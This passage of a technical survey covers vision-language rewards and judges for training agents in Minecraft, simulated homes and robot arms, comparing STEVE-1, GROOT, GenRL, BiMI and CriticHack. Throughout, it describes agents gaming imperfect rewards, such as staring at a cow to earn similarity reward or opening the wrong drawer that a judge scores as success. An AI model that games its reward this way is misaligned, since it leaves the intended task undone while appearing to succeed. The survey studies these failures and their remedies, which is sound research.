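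Testing in the real game is an independent check, because an agent that had only learned to fool the reward head would not obtain the items. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven episodes. An imitation agent based on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice in the world model improved on imitation at every stage, and most on the hardest items, so what the agent learned there evidently carried over to the game.

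Dreamer 4's diamond rate is much lower than Li and colleagues' 36.5 per cent, but the tasks differ. Dreamer 4 crafts through the game's menus with a mouse and trains without playing the game, while Li and colleagues' agent chooses among 14 simple actions and trains by playing. Reported rates vary even for the same agent. *RL-GPT* lists 2 per cent for DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer, while Li and colleagues list 0.01 per cent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds at least once within 100 million training steps, without human data.

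Dreamer 4's rewards cover only the 20 tasks in its event log, while MineCLIP can score how well a video matches any sentence. Researchers still use MineCLIP, but often as a baseline, as in *FOUNDER* (2025) and Chen and colleagues' *VLM-AR3L* (2026). These few examples, with Dreamer 4, suggest that video-text similarity is now used less as a training signal for Minecraft, though some leading agent may still use it.

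## Using a video as the goal

Researchers can also describe a task with a video, such as a short clip of a player milking a cow. They can reward an agent when its play resembles the clip, or they can train an agent to imitate recorded play and give it the clip as an instruction. Both methods turn the clip into an embedding, but only the first gives the agent a score to maximize.

### Rewarding an agent for matching a clip

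With MineCLIP as the encoder, the simplest reward of this kind would be

r = cosine similarity (embedding of the agent's last 16 frames, embedding of the demonstration)

A sentence like "milk a cow" doesn't specify most of the scene, so it fits a cow on a plain at noon as well as a cow in the snow at dusk. A clip shows one landscape (called a biome in Minecraft), in one light, from one camera angle, with one item in the player's hand, and the reward can depend on all of these.

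Suppose the demonstration shows a player milking a cow on a sunny plain. An agent that only stands in front of a cow on another sunny plain, holding an empty bucket, produces almost the same picture, because milking changes little more than the look of the bucket. An agent that milks a cow in a dark, snowy forest completes the task, but its clip looks quite different. Which agent scores higher depends on which differences the encoder has learned to ignore. Jiang and colleagues found that when the goal was a sentence, MineCLIP's reward was similarly high whenever the target was in the frame, so the agent with the empty bucket could well score higher.

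Researchers could reduce this problem by adding a negative clip, such as one of a player who stands in the same place with the same bucket but doesn't milk the cow. A softmax over the two clips would cancel most of what they share, but this would help only if the encoder could detect the milking.

Minecraft experiments that reward an agent for matching a video seem to be rare. The MineCLIP baseline in *FOUNDER*, for example, uses text prompts. GenRL is the closest published method, but its Minecraft test stopped before scoring any agent on a task.

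### GenRL: turning the clip into a target

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, compare the agent with a version of the video translated into the agent's own environment.

1. A world model, like the one in Dreamer 4, learns from recorded observations and actions.
2. InternVideo2, a general video-language model, computes an embedding of eight frames of the prompt video.
3. A network called the connector turns this embedding into a series of world-model states, which represent the task as it would look in the agent's environment.
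4. The agent practises inside the world model. At each step, its reward is the cosine similarity between its predicted state and the matching target state.

The translation removes some irrelevant differences. Agents could still learn when Mazzaglia and colleagues used drawings, AI-generated videos and clips from other camera angles as prompts. Researchers can also turn the connector's output back into pictures to check what the agent will be rewarded for before training it.

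The agent may need time to reach the start of the target sequence. For example, if it is lying on the ground and the video shows running, getting up can take longer than eight frames. GenRL therefore finds the point where the agent's imagined states best match the first eight target states. Before that point, it compares the agent's states with the first target state. After that point, it compares them with the later target states in order.

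An agent that freezes in the first pose soon stops matching the target when the task is running, but it could match all eight target states when the task is milking a cow, because those states might be nearly identical.

Mazzaglia and colleagues mainly tested GenRL on simulated walking bodies and a robot arm in a kitchen. It averaged 0.80 over 14 tasks described in text, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert. Rewarding plain similarity between the text and the last few frames gave at most 0.41 without a world model and 0.70 with one, so most of the gain came from the world model. With video prompts, GenRL again generally outperformed the other methods.

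For Minecraft, Mazzaglia and colleagues trained the model on about four million observations collected by a DreamerV3 agent, gave it text prompts, and turned the resulting targets into pictures. The pictures showed the right biomes but were blurry, and a larger model added only some detail. They think such targets might be good enough for navigating to a beach but not for attacking a zombie. They report no success rates for Minecraft and don't describe any test there with a video prompt.

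### STEVE-1: learning from what happened next

In *STEVE-1* (2023), Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues trained an agent to follow video goals without any reward. They fine-tuned VPT, the model that had learned to play from human videos, on 54 million frames of play paired with keyboard and mouse actions. Human contractors produced most of these frames, and VPT agents produced the rest.

1. Starting at the beginning of a recorded stretch of play, they pick a random moment 15 to 200 steps later, then another 15 to 200 steps after that, and so on.
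2. MineCLIP computes an embedding of the 16 frames that end at each of these moments.
3. This embedding becomes the goal for all the actions since the previous chosen moment.
4. VPT learns to predict each recorded action from the frames so far and the goal.

If a player in a recording chops through a tree trunk at step 150, the frames around step 150 can serve as the goal for the earlier steps, in which the player walks up to the tree and hits it. This method is called hindsight relabelling because it treats whatever happened as what the player was trying to do, so nobody has to label the recordings.

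To follow text, STEVE-1 needs a second model, called the prior, which turns MineCLIP's embedding of a sentence into an embedding of a matching video. Lifshitz and colleagues trained the prior on about 2,000 clips they had labelled by hand and 50,000 text-clip pairs that MineCLIP had matched. A user can then give the agent either a sentence or a 16-frame clip.

The fine-tuned agent often ignored its goal and played as VPT would. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with a method from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The model scores every action twice, with and without the goal, and combines the two scores (logits):

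score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

Suppose the agent chooses between attacking and walking on, and the goal raises the probability of attacking from 0.1 to 0.2. With λ at 7, the value used for video goals, the probability of attacking becomes 0.99. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with λ at 0.

In episodes of two and a half minutes, STEVE-1 with a relevant text instruction collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions, and travelled 4.3 times as far. Changing the instruction from "get dirt" to a string of phrases that all meant roughly the same thing raised the average amount of dirt collected from 9.2 blocks to 26.7. Video goals often worked better than text, perhaps because they are less ambiguous or because the prior loses part of a sentence's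 meaning.

Tasks with several steps were much harder. Given only a clip of the final step, the agent almost never built a tower or made wooden planks. When it was given a clip of gathering the materials and then one of using them, it built a tower in 50 per cent of episodes and made planks in 70 per cent.

### Why imitation doesn't reward staring

STEVE-1's policy is trained to make this sum as large as possible:

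sum of log π(recorded action | frames so far, goal embedding)

An action becomes more likely only if a player took it before a scene like the goal. Because the sum contains no similarity score, the agent isn't rewarded for discovering that a distant view of a cow already resembles the clip. The embedding can still be too vague to distinguish milking a cow from standing next to one, in which case the agent will imitate a mixture of what players did before both kinds of scene. If a third of those players were milking, the agent should milk the cow about a third of the time. An agent rewarded for similarity would instead learn whichever behavior gets a high score most easily.

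Guidance weakens this protection a little. By Bayes' rule, dividing an action's probability with the goal by its probability without the goal gives the factor by which the action raises the chance that the goal scene will follow. A large λ therefore favours the actions most strongly associated with the goal, even if players seldom took them, which makes guidance a limited kind of search for a high score. STEVE-1 worked best with λ between about 5 and 7 and got worse above that, although nobody has shown that the decline is related to reward hacking.

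### When the agent follows the wrong part of the clip

An agent that isn't rewarded for staring can still pursue the wrong goal. Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 eleven goal clips, ran ten episodes with each, and watched the recordings to see which of the eleven behaviors occurred. For six clips, the agent did what the clip showed in every episode. The table shows some of the less clear-cut results, as percentages of episodes.

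| Goal clip | Did what the clip showed | Most common other behavior |
|---|---|---|
| break wood | 100 | broke leaves (90) |
| look at the sky | 100 | opened the inventory (100) |
| break leaves | 70 | looked at the sky (80) |
| collect seeds | 50 | dug (100) |
| break a flower | 20 | swam (70) |

Some of these are easy to explain. An agent has to break leaves to reach some of the wood, and it has to look up to break them. To collect seeds, a player looks down and hits grass, which probably looks much like digging. Swimming may often have been an accident, since the agent also swam in 20 to 50 per cent of episodes for several unrelated goals. It is harder to explain why the agent opened the inventory in every episode with the sky clip. It did so in at most 30 per cent of episodes with any other clip, except the one that showed the inventory. Perhaps the sky and inventory clips have similar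 embeddings because very little moves in either.

Lifshitz and colleagues state that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 tasks, including these eleven. That seems generous for video goals, since when shown a clip of the task, the agent broke the flower in only 20 per cent of episodes and went underwater in 40 per cent.

They also describe several mistakes that fit an embedding of the general scene better than one of the task:

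- Shown a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead.
- Told to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing. With more data, the agent walked to a tree first.
- Shown a tower made of logs, the agent learned to gather logs and build a small tower. The material in the clip had become part of the goal. (This was useful here, because the agent needed something to build with.)

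Another problem came from clips that showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. When given one as a goal, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the clips that MineCLIP had matched to text for training the prior were like this, so Lifshitz and colleagues replaced each with the clip eight steps later. Nam and colleagues had noticed that MineCLIP often scores some other moment higher than the moment of success. In STEVE-1's training data, this produced goals that showed unfinished actions, which the agent imitated.

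These mistakes probably have more than one cause. A goal in training comes from at most ten seconds after the action, so it usually shows the same biome, light and held item as the agent's current view. These features say little about what to do next, so training pushes the policy somewhat toward ignoring them. But a user's clip may come from another landscape, and training included few goals that differ so much from the agent's surroundings.

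### GROOT: learning the encoder too

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced MineCLIP with an encoder trained together with the policy. The encoder condenses 128 frames of recorded play, about six seconds, into a goal embedding. The policy has to predict the actions in the same recording from that embedding and the frames so far. No text is involved, so instead of matching captions, the encoder has to keep whatever helps predict the player's actions.

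The model could take a shortcut by storing the actions themselves in the embedding. To discourage this, training penalizes the embedding for differing from what another encoder would predict from only the earlier frames. The penalty doubled the amount of seagrass the agent collected and raised the amount of wood by half. Enlarging the embedding from one goal vector to three reduced the average height of the pillars the agent built from 37.6 to 13.3, and the grass it collected from 23.8 pieces to 5.6. Cai and colleagues suspect that a larger embedding generalizes less well.

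The evaluation compared GROOT with STEVE-1 and other agents on 30 tasks. The reference videos came from a different biome, so the agent couldn't succeed just by reproducing the landscape. Ten players judged pairs of recordings, and GROOT's rating was 150 points above the next best agent's, which corresponds to winning 70 per cent of comparisons against it. GROOT's advantage was largest in building and using tools, where a clip of the whole process is more informative than a clip of the result. STEVE-1 with video goals did better than GROOT at crafting.

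The same difference appeared when the agents searched for diamonds. Both received a video of digging down and then one of mining horizontally. GROOT stayed at the right depth and found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16 per cent). STEVE-1 soon reached the unbreakable rock at the bottom and never found any. The gap in success could still be due to chance (p = 0.11 on Fisher's exact test), but the recorded depths support the idea that GROOT followed the process in the video more closely.

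GROOT often fails to select the right item because it has trouble recognizing the small item pictures at the bottom of the screen, and STEVE-1 has the same problem. GROOT's embeddings of chopping trees and harvesting crops also partly overlap, which Cai and colleagues attribute to both tasks being long series of attacks. The agent tended to wander off during some tasks, and they reduced this with guidance, using a video of aimless travel as the goal to subtract.

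Cai and colleagues report that GROOT is also "quite sensitive" to the choice of reference video. They attribute this to the training method, which includes no check that the embedding captures what a person would consider the point of the video. In the experiments, three players recorded two videos for each task, and the researchers used the one that best fitted the description, so an ordinary user's first attempt might work less well.

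*GROOT-2* (2024) describes two ways this can go wrong. In "mechanical imitation", the embedding encodes the sequence of actions in the video, and the agent repeats it regardless of what it sees. If the player turned right to reach a tree, the agent turns right even when its own tree is on the left. In "posterior collapse", the embedding contains so little information that the agent can't tell which task it should do. A stronger penalty on the embedding reduces the first problem but makes the second more likely. *GROOT-2* therefore adds weak supervision, using some labelled examples to tie the embeddings to what people mean by an instruction.

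Malato and colleagues' search agent is designed to copy players' actions, but it keeps checking whether they still fit. It searches for another similar moment when its VPT embedding drifts too far from that of the recording it is copying, or when it has followed one recording for too long. However, it still chooses recordings by similarity. In the maps Malato and colleagues drew of these embeddings, frames that looked alike were close together even when they came from different recordings. If two players stand in the same kind of field and only one is looking for a cave, the agent may copy the wrong one.

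## Similar rewards in robotics, phone control and simulated homes

Agents might stare at cows or at the sky only because Minecraft has blocky pictures and badly matched training clips. Researchers have trained agents on similar rewards in simulated homes, on phones and with robot arms, with mixed results. In one of the earlier experiments, the agents didn't seem to exploit the reward at all.

### A CLIP reward that agents did not exploit

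Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on a reward from CLIP models that they had not adapted to the environment, with no success signal from the simulator. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it near another one. In AndroidEnv, it had to open apps on an emulated phone. The reward was

r = 1 if P > β, otherwise 0

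Here β is a threshold and P is the softmax probability of the goal compared with a fixed set of other goals, which are much like MineCLIP's negative prompts. The episode ends as soon as the agent receives a reward.

This design stops an agent from collecting reward repeatedly by staring. Under MineDojo's DIRECT reward, an agent that keeps P at 0.6 receives reward at every step. Under this design with β at 0.9, the same agent gets nothing, and a view that scores 0.95 earns reward only once. But a single false positive earns as much as a real success, so an agent that finds a misleading view has no reason to continue with the task.

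The agents apparently didn't settle on such views. As their CLIP reward rose, so did the true reward, which Baumli and colleagues used only for evaluation. There was a steady gap between the two rewards, but the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". By reward hacking, they mean that the true reward falls while the CLIP reward keeps rising.

The training budget matters because an agent has to encounter a false positive by chance before it can learn to repeat it. If a misleading behavior occurs by chance once in 100,000 episodes, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. The definition also excludes agents that get better at both the task and exploiting the reward's errors at the same time.

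The tasks probably helped too, because completing them changes the picture a great deal, while milking a cow in Minecraft hardly changes it. An open calculator fills the phone's screen, and "find" in Playhouse means getting as close to the object as possible.

When Baumli and colleagues increased the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it classified recorded episodes more accurately, and agents trained on its rewards earned more true reward. The prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]", perhaps because internet captions usually describe pictures and seldom give commands. MineCLIP learned from players' speech, so descriptive prompts may not have the same advantage in Minecraft.

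### False positives from cosine similarity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They tested agents in three games with rare rewards: *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game; Minigrid, a set of grid mazes; and Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agents followed a list of instructions written by experts and earned extra reward when the cosine similarity between their behaviour and the current instruction was high.

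Huang and colleagues describe two ways this similarity can mislead. In "state entanglement", an instruction and a behavior share most of their content but lead to different results. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close. In "composition insensitivity", the score doesn't reflect missing steps or the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for just picking up the tool.

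To test for these problems, they spoiled matching pairs of instructions and recordings by playing recordings backwards, adding "do not" to instructions, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step out. The models still gave many of the spoiled pairs high scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

The table shows scores for one of Huang and colleagues' two similarity rewards, the one that uses only the current frame. "Novelty" is a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and BiMI is their proposed remedy. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

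| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the similarity reward than with no extra reward. In Minigrid and Crafter, their scores fell by about half.

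Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, where the agent succeeds but gets no reward. They compared two artificial rewards. One left out x per cent of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at x per cent of the places on the map. Agents did worse with the second reward.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because x per cent of the places on the map can be far more than x per cent of the subgoals. On a map with 1,000 places and ten subgoals worth 1 each, setting x to 10 would remove one subgoal but add 100 false rewards, worth 10 in total. The experiment shows that small false rewards can do a lot of damage when there are many of them, as there are for a Minecraft agent rewarded at every step. It doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

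Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. If the extra reward never overestimates how close the agent is to its goal, a known result bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. A single false positive can break this condition, but false negatives can't. However, a weaker guarantee doesn't mean the policy will be worse.

### BiMI: a single reward, reduced when it comes too often

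BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) pays for each instruction at most once:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0)

The term in brackets is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 if it doesn't. p is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the similarity reached q. If the similarity for "climb the ladder" reached q at 2 per cent of those steps, the agent gets 0.98 for a match. If it reached q at 40 per cent, the match is probably too easy, and the agent gets 0.6. If the view matched the instruction at every step, the agent gets nothing.

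To set q, Huang and colleagues score a sample of genuine successes and choose a threshold that most of them pass. This limits how many successes the reward misses, but not how many failures pass, because the sample contains only successes.

BiMI's gains depend on what it is compared with. For the reward in the table, Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67 per cent over the similarity reward, which was itself worse than using none. BiMI with novelty clearly beat novelty alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* and roughly matched it in Minigrid. In Crafter, the game most like Minecraft, it scored 11.0, while novelty alone scored 19.7 and no extra reward scored 16.8. With their other similarity reward, which compares changes over time, the combination scored 13.1 in Crafter, still below both.

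Subtracting p seems to be part of the problem in Crafter, where the score was 10.7 with the threshold alone and 8.0 with the subtraction added. An instruction may pass often because the agent actually carries it out often, and BiMI reduces the reward in that case too.

### Measuring the change from a neutral description

Another remedy for cosine similarity removes the parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call it goal-baseline regularization. The researcher writes a goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a neutral baseline, "a humanoid robot". The line through their two embeddings runs from the ordinary state to the desired one. The reward is

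R = 1 − ½ × ‖α × proj(s) + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

Here s is the image embedding and g is the goal embedding, both scaled to length 1, and proj(s) is the point on the line closest to s. The setting α determines how far the image embedding moves towards the line. At α = 0 it doesn't move, and R equals the cosine similarity between s and g. At α = 1, only its position along the line affects R.

A small example with three numbers per embedding shows the effect. The goal is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the baseline is (0.8, −0.6, 0), so the second number measures kneeling. The third represents something irrelevant, such as an unusual background.

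| Image | Embedding | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kneeling, unusual background | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| standing, ordinary background | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Plain similarity gives the standing robot the higher reward because of the background, but both regularized versions give it to the kneeling one. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend setting α between 0 and 1 because the line may not capture everything relevant.

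The regularized reward is closely related to negative prompts. With the baseline as the only negative prompt, a softmax depends on the image's similarity to the goal minus its similarity to the baseline. At α = 1, the regularized reward depends on the same difference, so the two rank images in the same order until the image passes the goal's position on the line. But the softmax gets close to 1 once the image is slightly more similar to the goal than to the baseline, so a better view adds almost nothing. The regularized reward keeps rising until the image reaches the goal's position, which might encourage an agent to keep approaching a cow.

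Rocamonde and colleagues did not test the method in Minecraft, where the baseline could be "a cow on a plain" and the goal "milking a cow". But the method wouldn't stop an agent from collecting reward at every step. In the example above, even the robot that stands still earns 0.82 per step.

The experiments avoided this problem because most of the tasks were poses. A robot that has to kneel should stay in the position that earns the most reward, even though the same behavior in Minecraft would be staring. Human raters found a success rate of 100 per cent for five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, and zero for crossed arms and standing on one leg. These agents used plain similarity (α = 0). In a separate test on kneeling, regularization brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for smaller models, but Rocamonde and colleagues don't report that it raised the success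 rate.

Two other results are relevant to Minecraft. With the simulator's original, abstract-looking textures, the robot knelt in 36 per cent of episodes, compared with 91 per cent with more realistic ones. This fits the failure of unadapted CLIP in MineDojo. The robot learned to kneel with only the largest of four CLIP models.

### A nut-assembly task that was never solved

The much more capable models of 2026 can still have these problems, even if larger models give better rewards. Many of them can be given a video and asked whether a robot has completed its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, as the only source of reward for a simulated robot arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. The model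 often reported success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

A model designed for robots can make the same mistake. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video of a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it five out of five, although the monkey was still in the air above the towel. The model also gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

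Gumbsch and colleagues try to correct such errors by rewriting the prompt before training begins.

1. A person records a few successful demonstrations and marks when the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments. Most of these clips show an unfinished task.
3. Qwen3-VL judges the clips with the current prompt.
4. A second model sees some of the errors and suggests a new prompt.
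5. The program keeps the new prompt if it scores better, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. Accepting unfinished clips therefore counts 100 times as much as rejecting finished ones. On a task where the arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin, the share of unfinished clips accepted fell from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the share of finished clips accepted also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent.

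With weights like these, the search can easily end in a prompt that rejects everything. Such a prompt scores 1.000, the prompt for the can scores 1.007, and a perfect one would score 1.010. Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search ten times from different starting points to avoid this.

The zero comes from the same three demonstrations used to choose the prompt, and every failure among the clips is a successful attempt that isn't finished yet. None shows the arm dropping the can beside the bin or picking up something else. The training results are better evidence because they were measured with the simulator's true success signal. On four simulated tasks, including the nut assembly, the new prompts raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, agents trained with the new prompt did about as well as with a hand-written success test, and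 about 20 points better than with the original prompt.

The agents in these experiments also learned directly from the demonstrations, so they started close to the right behavior. They received a reward only at the end of each episode and therefore couldn't collect it repeatedly by staring.

### Accepting only confident answers

A simpler way to make a model stricter is to accept a success only when the model is confident in it. In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy practises inside a world model, and a smaller version of Qwen3-VL judges the attempts. The policy then imitates the attempts that pass, much as MineDojo's agents imitated their best episodes. The judge passed too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no, so *VLAW* accepts an attempt only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8.

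They checked both rules against human labels for 40 attempts. With the plain answer, the results were:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

Of the 23 accepted attempts, 8 (35 per cent) were failures. Guo and colleagues report that the threshold substantially reduced accepted failures. It probably also rejects more real successes, but this matters little here because the world model can generate as many new attempts as training requires.

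The 35 per cent applies to a sample in which over half the attempts succeeded. The plain answer would do worse with a weaker policy. If one attempt in ten succeeded and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 85 per cent of the accepted attempts would be failures. The error rates are also uncertain. The judge made eight mistakes on 18 failures, which is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 69 per cent.

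After two rounds, the policy completed 86.8 per cent of real-world trials, up from 46.0 per cent. A policy that imitated only real successes, without imagined ones, reached 75.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so how much it contributed to this gain is unknown.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check for imagined attempts. When a judge labels an attempt a success, the method runs the same actions through the world model again with different random noise, and discards the attempt if the judge labels the second video a failure. This should catch successes that the world model generated by accident, but it can't catch an error that the judge makes every time, such as accepting the wrong object.

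### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied that error in *CriticHack*. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained it with Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots, and used the simulator to record which drawer moved. They also ran the trained policies on a physical arm. The table shows how often each policy succeeded and how often it failed by opening the upper drawer, in per cent.

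| Trained on | Success (simulated) | Wrong drawer (simulated) | Success (real) | Wrong drawer (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reward yet | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| simulator's success signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

With Robometer, the success rate and the rate of the specific failure both rose. By the definition Baumli and colleagues used, this isn't reward hacking, because the true reward never fell. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the reward worked.

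Checking Robometer's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognize. When the policy failed by opening the upper drawer, the figure fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy under such a restriction makes each outcome more or less frequent according to

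new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. The example below uses shares close to the real ones, invented scores and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.80 | 34% |
| upper drawer opened | 14% | 0.75 | 25% |
| other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 41% |

Opening the upper drawer, which is the wrong one, scores lower than success but still becomes more frequent because it mostly replaces attempts that score even lower. With a much smaller β, opening the correct drawer would eventually replace opening the wrong one, but only if successes score higher. On a second drawer layout, Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer above the correct one.

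The formula needs only attempts from the untrained policy, so researchers can use it before training. On a task where the arm had to stack a red cube that had a decoy beside it, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent, while it eliminated such attempts in the other two.

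A confidence threshold doesn't help against this failure. Robometer's published training recipe uses a rule similar to Baumli and colleagues', ending the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, the prediction passed that threshold in 89 per cent of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer, but in only 73 per cent of the successful ones. A higher threshold could easily reject more successes than failures.

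Luo and colleagues' own remedy is to re-render the video of the attempt before Robometer scores it, with every object that the instruction doesn't name put back in its original place. The upper drawer then appears not to have moved, so opening it earns no reward. Trained this way, the simulated arm succeeded in 31.3 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0 per cent, about the same as when trained on the simulator's success signal. On the physical arm, the figures were 18.3 and 10.8 per cent.

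The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene. In Minecraft, it might stop an agent from earning reward by hunting a sheep when told to hunt a cow. It would not stop an agent from earning reward by staring at the right cow, because that agent hasn't moved anything the renderer could put back.
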